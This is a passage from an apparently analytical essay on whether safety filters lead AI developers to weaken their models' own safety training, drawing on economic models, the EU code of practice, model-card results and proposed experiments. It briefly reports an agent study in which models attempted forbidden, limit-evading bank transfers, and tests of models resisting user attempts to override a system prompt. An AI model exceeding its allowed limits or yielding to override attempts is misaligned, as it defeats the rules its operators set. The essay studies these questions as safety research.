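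*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) also works outside the chatbot. It trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other while the chatbot's weights stay fixed. The defender writes a short text to place before the user's prompt. In one mode, this text is meant to activate the chatbot's existing safety behaviour. In the other, the system blocks the prompt if it predicts that the text would make the chatbot refuse.

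A developer could attach such a defender to any new model, and might then see less need to train the model itself. But both modes rely on refusals the chatbot learned in earlier safety training. If the developer cut that training because the defender was doing well, the defender would probably do worse.

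## How supply chains and rules divide the work of safety

Premise 3 of the compensation hypothesis is that nothing outside the firm corrects a developer that does less safety training because it has filters. Customers might correct this by paying more for a model that is safe without filters, and regulators might by requiring one.

Two recent, purely theoretical papers model how an AI supplier and its customers share safety work. Both treat safety as a quantity that the supplier and the customer can each add to, and neither models filters specifically. To apply them here, we interpret the supplier's contribution as the safety of the bare model and the customer's as a filter.

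### When a weak rule lowers safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study a "generalist" that builds a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that adapts it for a field such as law or healthcare. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The generalist then invests in the model's performance and safety. The specialist adds to both and sells the product. The two firms share the revenue, and neither gets anything if one drops out.

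In their basic numerical case, revenue equals performance plus safety, the firms split it equally, and each firm's cost is the square of what it adds. Looking at safety alone, if the generalist adds g and the specialist adds s, then

generalist's gain = ½(g + s) − g²

specialist's gain = ½(g + s) − s²

With no rule, each firm adds 0.25, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

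Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, a level the firms already exceed. The generalist now adds nothing and relies on the law to make the specialist reach 0.4 alone, because this raises the generalist's gain from safety from 0.1875 to 0.2. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Without the rule, the generalist couldn't have relied on the specialist to reach 0.4, because the specialist would have added only 0.25 however little the generalist did.

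The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows this rule and several others. Each firm's profit includes its earnings from performance, which are the same in every row.

| Minimum safety required | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
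| Specialist 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Generalist 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Generalist 0.1, specialist 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A minimum safety level imposed on the specialist alone lowers total safety if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. A higher minimum raises total safety but can leave the bare model less safe. At a minimum of 0.7, a regulator who tested only the finished product would see safety rise from 0.5 to 0.7 but would miss the fall in the generalist's contribution from 0.25 to zero. The generalist has to contribute again only when the minimum exceeds 0.75, because the specialist would otherwise lose money and drop out.

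Laufer and colleagues find that a rule on the generalist alone never backfires, but a rule on both firms can if the generalist's minimum is too low to matter, as in the row with 0.1. With minimums of 0.5 and 1.0, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they would with no rule. The firms couldn't reach this outcome by agreement without the rule, because the specialist's promise wouldn't be credible. Once the generalist had added 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25.

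These results extend beyond the example. The paper proves that whenever costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in safety and performance anyway, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. Some slightly stricter pair of rules makes both firms better off, provided that safety and performance don't affect each other's costs too strongly. In simulations, weak rules could still backfire when the firms bargained over how to split the revenue.

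However, the model has only one firm at each stage and a regulator that can measure safety and punish any shortfall. Every unit of safety in the model also brings in the same revenue, so the specialist's work never makes the generalist's less valuable. Premise 1 is therefore false in this model, and the generalist cuts its effort only because of the rule.

### When customers pay for a safer model

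*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition between customers. A provider first decides how much safety data to train its model on. It then negotiates a fee with each of several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customer service. Each firm can do more safety training of its own before deciding how much to produce. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel agency pays for it, not the provider. The provider still gains from safety, because firms will pay a higher fee for a model that saves them money.

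Each firm has a target level of safety, beyond which more training would cost more than the accidents it would prevent. The firm makes up the difference between the provider's contribution and that target. If the target is 100, each firm adds 70 when the provider's training contributes 30, and 40 when it contributes 60. Users get 100 in both cases, because the provider's work replaces the firms' work one for one until it passes the target.

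Below the target, the provider's training saves its customers the expense of preventing accidents but doesn't prevent any additional ones. The provider recovers part of that saving through its fees, in proportion to its bargaining power, so it may do less training than would be best for the industry. It does more when it has more customers, because the same training benefits all of them, and with enough customers it may do so much that they add nothing of their own.

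Cheap filters could therefore weaken the bare model through the market. If the firms' own safety work becomes cheaper, the provider's work saves them less, so the provider has less reason to do it. Suppose the provider's contribution grows with the square root of its safety data, and doubling total safety halves the cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, halving the firms' cost of adding safety would then raise the total safety of the finished products by about 41% but cut the provider's safety data to a quarter, making the model inside them less safe. Tsoy's firms add training data rather than filters, but a filter that adds around 1% to computing costs, as Anthropic's does, could have a similar effect if the firms accepted it as a replacement for training.

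The next table, derived from the same formulas, covers the case where the firms do some of the safety work themselves both before and after the change.

| Government action | Provider's safety work | Each firm's safety work | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a minimum for finished products above the current level | Same | More | More |
| Audit the provider's model and require more safety | More | Less | Same |
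| Increase fines on firms for accidents | Same | More | More |
| Subsidise the firms' safety work | Less | More | More |
| Subsidise the provider's safety work | More | Less | Same |

Only auditing or subsidising the provider makes the bare model safer, and neither changes total safety unless it raises the provider's safety above the firms' target. A government that judged its policies by counting accidents would therefore prefer the other three, which leave the bare model unchanged or make it less safe. That would be a mistake if filters sometimes fail completely, which Tsoy's model doesn't include.

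Making the provider liable for accidents may not help either. Tsoy finds that if the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and nobody's safety work changes. Adding new liability can raise or lower investment, because it makes accidents more expensive but the whole business less profitable. Very strict rules may also drive firms to stop using the model or the provider to leave the market.

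In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce total safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model's simplified quadratic costs and its lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining. The customers in the two models also behave differently. Tsoy's firms make up any shortfall in safety whether or not the law requires it, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds a fixed amount of safety unless the law requires more. A company resembles the specialist if it buys a standard filter and never checks what gets past it, and resembles Tsoy's firms if it keeps testing its product until accidents are rare enough.

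Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main target of filters like Constitutional Classifiers++. Tsoy also assumes that enforcement is perfect and that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful. However, the Arabic models that Zbib and colleagues trained refused many more harmless requests as they became safer.

### What the EU code accepts

The European Union has the most detailed public rules on this question. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes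 that following the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

In the Future of Life Institute's unofficial copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, Measure 5.1 requires signatories to use "appropriate" safety mitigations that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks. Its eight examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and training the model to refuse. The list ends with "and/or", so signatories don't have to use both. Under one of the recitals, if a developer can show equal or better safety by more efficient means, others should consider adopting them. A developer that found filters cheaper than further safety training could cite this recital in its favour.

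Other provisions limit how far a developer can rely on a filter. The mitigations must suit the way the developer releases the model, so a filter would poorly protect a model whose weights anyone can download and run without it. When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for people circumventing or switching off the mitigations. A developer that relied entirely on its filter would need a large margin, but the measure gives no figure.

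The code does require tests without safeguards, but these aren't quite filters-off tests. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must normally give some independent evaluators access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" version if one exists. Developers train a helpful-only model to comply with requests, including harmful ones, so its answers show what the model can do but not how well the released model's safety training works. Measure 7.3 has a similar gap because it requires the developer, in a confidential report to the EU's AI Office, to compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

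Suppose a helpful-only model answers 99% of harmful requests and the released system answers 0.1%. The bare model might answer 2% or 60%, and we couldn't tell which from the first two figures. Measures 3.5 and 7.3 don't specifically require developers to report the bare model's rate, although a thorough developer could include it.

The AI Office could still notice a fall in safety training and correct the developer. Measure 7.1 requires the same report to describe the model's training methods and data, and how they differ from those of the company's other models. If a developer had cut the number of refusal examples from one model to the next, the change ought to appear there. Signatories must also update the report when a model's behaviour changes enough to undermine the case for releasing it. The public and the developer's customers can't count on seeing any of this, because signatories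 have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

The code also governs companies' own safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the code's measures with frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A signatory's framework must normally sort models into risk tiers and describe in general terms the mitigations each tier needs. The company must base the tiers on what a model can do, and can choose to also consider what it tends to do, such as how readily it helps with an attack. A company could therefore satisfy this part of the code by promising filters and refusal training for a dangerous model, without setting a limit on how often the bare model may give a harmful answer.

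### Asking for evidence on each layer

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should cover alignment training, which shapes the model itself; containment, which limits what it can reach; and monitoring, which tracks what it does. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Filters would fit best under monitoring. If a developer had to support the claim about training with separate evidence, it couldn't use a good filter result to make up for weak refusals, as Measure 5.1 might allow.

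How well this would prevent compensation depends on what counts as evidence. A description of the training methods would be easy to write and would reveal little. Testing each newly released model on the same requests, with its filters off, would expose a decline in the model's own safety. But a developer could disclose the decline and release the model anyway, unless the rules also set a minimum level of safety. That minimum would have to be high enough to change what developers do. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a requirement of 0.1 on the generalist didn't stop it from cutting its safety work by more than half.

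Someone outside the company would also have to check the evidence. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts on independent audits before release. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% of respondents agreed that these audits would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought them technically feasible. These are opinions about audits in general. To check the safety training, an auditor would need access to the model without its filters.

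Testing each layer costs money, and testing the layers one at a time isn't enough, because safeguards can fail on the same requests. Three layers that can each be on or off make eight combinations to test. The results may also show attackers where the bare model is weakest, which is a reason to give the details to auditors rather than publish them.

A minimum standard for the bare model would have greater drawbacks than the tests. In the single-developer example, such a standard was worthwhile only if the developer had badly overrated its filter. It could also make the model refuse more harmless requests, and it would hinder sensible divisions of labour, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to cyber defenders.

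Regulators could avoid some of these drawbacks by requiring developers to report how their models perform on every subject with filters off, but letting them justify weak results. A developer that relied mainly on its filter to stop hacking requests would have to report how often the model complied without the filter, how often the filter missed such requests, and what it would do if the filter got worse. It could still train the model less on that subject, but it would have to defend the decision to regulators who had seen those results.

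## Why the effect is hard to isolate

Even if a regulator had filters-off results for every model, it would struggle to tell whether a filter had caused a weak result. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model twice, telling the safety team once to expect a filter and once to expect none, and then test both versions without a filter. If the version trained when the team expected a filter were less safe, that expectation would be the likely cause.

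Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking". It relied instead on economic theory and examples from other industries, such as early airlines that sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares competitive. It also said the evidence was mixed on whether companies take more risks when they expect a government to rescue them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies may have to choose between faster releases and spending on risk reduction, but its discussion of competition mentions no measurements of that spending. Tsoy's model is theoretical and also contains no such measurements.

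A filters-off test can't replace the missing comparison, because it removes the filter only after training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) illustrates the difference, although its guardrail is part of the model's context, not a separate filter. The main test removes the guardrail only for evaluation. One training method, GRPO, produced the highest average reward with the guardrail present but no improvement on new prompts without it. A small additional run removed the guardrail from training too, and the rate of unsafe answers over the first five checkpoints ranged from 16.3% to 21.4%. The paper warns that this run has no matched counterpart, so the run can't show whether training without the guardrail makes a model safer.

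### A near miss at OpenAI

OpenAI came close to making the comparison by accident in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download and run without OpenAI's filters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protections on the models OpenAI serves itself. The safety team therefore knew that many people would use the models without those protections. The card compares both models with o4-mini, which OpenAI had released earlier that year through its own services.

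If the prospect of a filter weakens safety training, the gpt-oss models should be safer than o4-mini. On a set of difficult, mostly multi-turn conversations, gpt-oss-120b did better than o4-mini in nine of 11 categories, equally well in one and worse in one. In the tests on threatening harassment, for instance, it avoided unsafe answers 83% of the time and o4-mini 70%. The two models resisted known jailbreaks about equally well. But gpt-oss-120b was worse at obeying a system prompt when a user tried to override it. In a test where the system prompt told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, gpt-oss-120b passed 78% of the time and o4-mini 92%.

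These results slightly favor the compensation hypothesis, but other differences between the models could explain them. OpenAI had introduced the difficult conversations with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, so the gpt-oss team may have had a chance to work on the weaknesses they revealed. OpenAI also can't withdraw open weights or add safeguards to them after release, which is a reason to train open models carefully whether or not filters affect the training of other models. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, was also going to be released without an OpenAI filter, but it beat o4-mini in only seven categories and did worse in four. OpenAI doesn't state in the card's safety section whether any filters were running when it tested o4-mini.

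### Other causes of the same pattern

Developers tend to put their strongest filters on their most capable models, and greater capability can change how a model responds to harmful requests. A more capable model may correctly process a disguised request that an older one would have misread, and so give a harmful answer that looks like a result of weaker safety training. It may also apply its safety training better, which could hide a real cut in that training.

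Comparing successive models can be misleading. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving a training method rather than a filter. OpenAI had trained its model o3 to refuse harmful requests, and the later GPT-5 Thinking to give "safe completions", which help as far as the safety rules allow. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on malicious requests by 10 percentage points. But when the researchers applied the two methods to otherwise matching models, those models were about equally safe on malicious requests. Most of the 10-point gap therefore probably came from other differences between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, although the new method may also work better in a stronger model. Someone who compared only the released models would have overestimated the method's effect, and could overestimate a filter's effect in the same way.

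The safe-completion method also shows how refusals can fall because the developer has changed its goal. During training, the reward for an answer is

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Step-by-step instructions for stealing a particular car would score 0 for safety and earn nothing. (These scores are invented.) The model learns to give the overview, so a test that counts refusals will show a decline. If the developer had added a filter at about the same time, an outsider might wrongly conclude that the filter had led it to neglect safety.

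OpenAI said it made the change because refusal training depends too much on how a request sounds. In one of the paper's examples, o3 refused a question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but gave full technical details when asked for the same information in drier language. A developer may also reduce refusals because users complain about over-refusal. The reduction counts as compensation only if the developer would have kept more of the refusals without a filter, and we can't determine that from the refusal rate or the complaints.

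Comparing different companies can produce the opposite error, because companies that care more about safety may adopt filters first. Suppose only a careful company has a filter. Tested without it, the company's model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests, while a careless company's model gives them to 6%. An outsider might conclude that filters are associated with better safety training. But without a filter to rely on, the careful company might have trained its model to reach 1%, in which case having the filter doubled the rate.

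A weak bare model may also be the reason for the filter. If a company discovers just before release that its new model readily explains how to make a nerve agent, adding a filter may be faster than retraining. Outsiders then see a filter and a weak model together and may blame the filter for the weakness. A weakness that existed before anyone planned the filter can't be a response to it. But companies don't usually announce when they start planning a filter, and a team may put less effort into safety training long before the filter appears.

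### Spending that outsiders can't see

Safety budgets would help to separate these explanations, but companies rarely publish them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the 2025 index also changed many of the indicators and added new companies. It found that companies were especially secretive about their training data and computing.

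One indicator covers how a company divides computing among the teams that build and release a model, and others cover the total cost of the model and the effect of its safety measures. None specifically covers how much the company spends on safety training and how much on filters. Companies can also stop disclosing useful data before it forms a series. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, disclosed the computing it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

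Public targets for safety spending are poor evidence of how much safety training a company's models receive. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites this pledge and a later call by Bengio and colleagues for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A company could meet either target while cutting the training that teaches its current chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

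The paper also notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research. Safety training and filters can be just as hard to separate. The Qwen developers, for example, used their filter to judge answers during safety training, so the cost of building it could reasonably count as spending on either one. A company that reclassified such costs would appear to have changed its priorities even if its work stayed the same.

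A company may continue safety work without reporting it publicly. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, relied on public documents and acknowledges that it probably underestimated what companies do. To reduce this underestimate, the researchers invited 178 companies to make corrections. They suggest that surveys and interviews could reveal more, and that incident reports and enforcement actions could provide independent evidence. Interviews with safety staff at AI developers would be particularly useful, because these employees may know whether a manager cut a training project after seeing the filter's results.

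### What a filter hides from a tester

A filter can block so much that outsiders learn almost nothing about the model behind it. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 AI models on 600 logic puzzles, most of them hidden in invented documents such as letters and shipping records. The puzzles were harmless, but content filters blocked 585 of the 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1. Only 14 attempts produced an answer, and those scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for recovering the facts of the puzzle. Because missing answers counted as failures, the model averaged 0.023, by far the lowest of the 25. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had 206 blocks and averaged 0.625, so someone who saw only the averages might think the newer model had lost most of its ability to reason.

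The same problem is worse in a safety test. Suppose a filter blocks 585 of 600 harmful requests before the model answers, and the model handles the other 15 safely. If nobody tests the model without the filter, the model's own rate of harmful answers across all 600 requests could be anything from 0% to 97.5%. The 15 visible answers also may not be typical. In Eisner's test of Claude Opus 5, the filters blocked all 120 puzzles in formal notation but only 56 of the other 480. A tester who saw only the answers couldn't tell how the model handles formal notation. Eisner attributes the blocks to the provider's filters, but programmers can't always tell a filter's block from a model's refusal.

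Tests of AI agents have a similar problem when they count only the actions that succeed. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two open models to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to avoid this limit. The software blocked forbidden transfers in one version of the test, but only recorded them and let them through in the other.

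When the task required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the version with blocking and completed violations in 41% of cases in the version without it. A test that counted only completed violations would have missed the blocked attempts, making the model seem much safer than it was.

The two percentages come from separate runs, and nothing was blocked in the second, so they don't show that blocking stopped half of the attempts. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to enforcement by the environment, but that can't fully explain it if the second version let violations through. They also report that the model received the same information in both versions and that they had turned off random variation in its outputs. Yet in their example, the model began with a single $2,000 transfer in one version and a $1,000 transfer in the other, so something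 else may have differed between the runs. A better test would record attempts and completed violations in the same run. It would also check the model's reasoning, since some attempts in the arithmetic tasks may have been miscalculations.

Even a test with the filters off can miss a change in safety training if its questions are too easy. On OpenAI's older test of disallowed content, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini both avoided unsafe answers at least 95% of the time in every category. On the harder conversations, their scores for threatening harassment differed by 14 percentage points. Counting unsafe answers can also mislead when some are much worse than others. Yuan and colleagues rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. If a new model gave twice as many unsafe answers as its predecessor but nearly all of them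 were trivial, its safety training might have improved.

### Comparing subjects with and without a filter

Some of these problems become smaller if we compare different subjects within one company. Suppose a developer adds a filter for biology but not for fraud, and tests its bare model on both subjects before and after the change. Harmful answers rise from 2% to 5% in biology and from 2% to 4% in fraud. Someone who looked only at biology would blame the filter for all three points. But harmful answers about fraud rose by two points without a filter, perhaps because the developer was trying to reduce over-refusal in general. If biology would have risen by the same two points anyway, one point remains for the filter to explain:

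(5% − 2%) − (4% − 2%) = 1 percentage point

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that changes both subjects equally, such as a new training goal. It also removes stable differences between companies, because both subjects belong to the same company.

The estimate is correct only if harmful answers in the two subjects would have risen equally without the filter. This is doubtful because developers choose which subjects to filter, and they are likely to choose those where a new model has become more dangerous. If the new model had learned much more about biology but little more about fraud, the extra point could come from its new knowledge. Results from earlier models would provide a partial check. If harmful answers in biology and fraud had moved together through several releases before the filter, the assumption would be more believable,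 although something else could still have changed when developers added the filter.

The two subjects should also start from similar rates of harmful answers. Otherwise, the result can depend on whether the increases are compared in percentage points or in proportion to the starting rates, and the data can't show which comparison is right. Suppose harmful answers about fraud had instead risen from 10% to 20%. That is a rise of 10 points, against only three for biology, so the filter would seem to have made biology safer by seven points. But fraud would only have doubled while biology rose two and a half times, so in proportional terms the filter would seem to have made biology less safe.

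Spillovers from the biology filter to training on fraud would also bias the estimate. The company might move staff from biology to fraud, making the model safer on fraud than it would have been without the filter. Or the whole safety team might relax because the company now has a filter, making the model less safe on both subjects. In every row of the next table, the test results are 5% for biology and 4% for fraud, so the method always gives an estimate of one percentage point.

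| Invented case | Both subjects' rate if there had been no filter | True effect on biology | True effect on fraud | Estimated effect on biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 4% | +1 point | None | +1 point |
| Staff move from biology to fraud | 4.5% | +0.5 points | −0.5 points | +1 point |
| The whole team relaxes | 3% | +2 points | +1 point | +1 point |

The estimate is twice the true effect when staff move to fraud, and half of it when the whole team relaxes. A researcher could look for these spillovers by asking the company where it moved its staff, or by adding a third subject that a separate team handles.

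Random variation can also easily hide an effect of one point. With 1,000 independent requests in each of the four tests, the 95% margin of error is about 2.2 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 5,000 requests per test, or 20,000 in all. Using the same requests before and after would probably reduce this number. But more requests won't correct for differences between training runs, because the same recipe can produce a somewhat safer or less safe model by chance.

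Anthropic may already have suitable data, since its filters cover some subjects and not others. If it has kept results on both kinds of subject from earlier models tested without filters, it could check whether the models' safety on each filtered subject worsened, relative to the unfiltered ones, when it added that subject's filter.

### Tests that could measure it

Repeated tests with the filters off would be a good start, provided that they cover several models from before a filter's introduction and several from after, and that the developer keeps the requests secret so that nobody can train on them. The tests should record harmful answers, their severity, refusals and over-refusals separately. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that would encourage part of this. It covers whether the developer has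 rerun safety tests after changing a model to see if anything got worse, along with the size of the test set, the evaluator and the date, and it has sections for subjects such as medical advice, self-harm and child safety. A completed checklist would not be enough, because researchers need the actual rates and the same tests each time.

Changes to existing filters would provide further evidence. When a company narrows a filter, the compensation hypothesis predicts that the company will do more safety training on the requests that now get through. Researchers could look for this in models released after Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. The hypothesis would gain support if later models handled the newly unfiltered requests much better but handled still-filtered requests the same as before. That result could also reflect a sensible division of labour between filters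 and training, so researchers would need to ask how the company had planned the change.

Companies could also disclose their safety training budgets, at least to an auditor. Useful figures would include staff time, computing and the number of training examples for each subject, for several models before and after a filter was added. Companies should report these figures alongside the filters-off results, because training can improve even when the budget shrinks. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, two methods that used 30 prompts improved safety, as measured without the guardrail, more than GRPO did with 1,000. A company that switched from 1,000 prompts to 30 would seem to have cut its effort by 97%, even if its model became safer.

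Budgets and repeated tests would still leave some doubt about cause, which an experiment could reduce. Yuan and colleagues provide an example of a controlled comparison. They trained two models with the same architecture, initial training data and amount of safety training, varying only the kind of safety training. They then tested both on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each prompt. As a check on the automatic grader, human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's.

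The experiment suggested earlier, in which half of the engineers expect a filter to protect the finished model, would have to differ from this design in one respect. Yuan and colleagues fixed the amount of safety training, but under the hypothesis that amount changes when engineers expect a filter. The experimenters should randomly choose which teams of engineers expect a filter, give every team the same starting model and maximum budget, and let each team decide when to stop safety training. Teams should be able to spend unused money on something else worthwhile, such as making the model better at coding. Otherwise they would have no reason to stop early, and the experiment would not reproduce the choice that real developers face.

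The number of teams matters more than the number of engineers. With only two teams, a difference between their models could just mean that one team was better. With three teams in each group, there are 20 ways to divide the six teams, so the three that expected a filter would produce the three least safe models by chance one time in 20. With four teams in each group, the equivalent result would happen by chance one time in 70. Using small open models would keep the cost down, and the experimenters wouldn't need to release any of them.

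Participants in an experiment should be people who do safety training, unlike the online volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game. Even experienced engineers might behave differently in one, because no product launch depends on their work. A company could make the test more realistic by running it during its own development work. It could choose several topics it plans to filter, announce filters for a random half of them, and delay the other announcements until the training teams had finished. Testing the model with filters off would show whether the announcements had weakened its safety training on the topics in the first half. The company could then repair any weaknesses before release. If the same people worked on both groups of topics, their work on one could still affect the other and bias the result, so each group would need its own staff.
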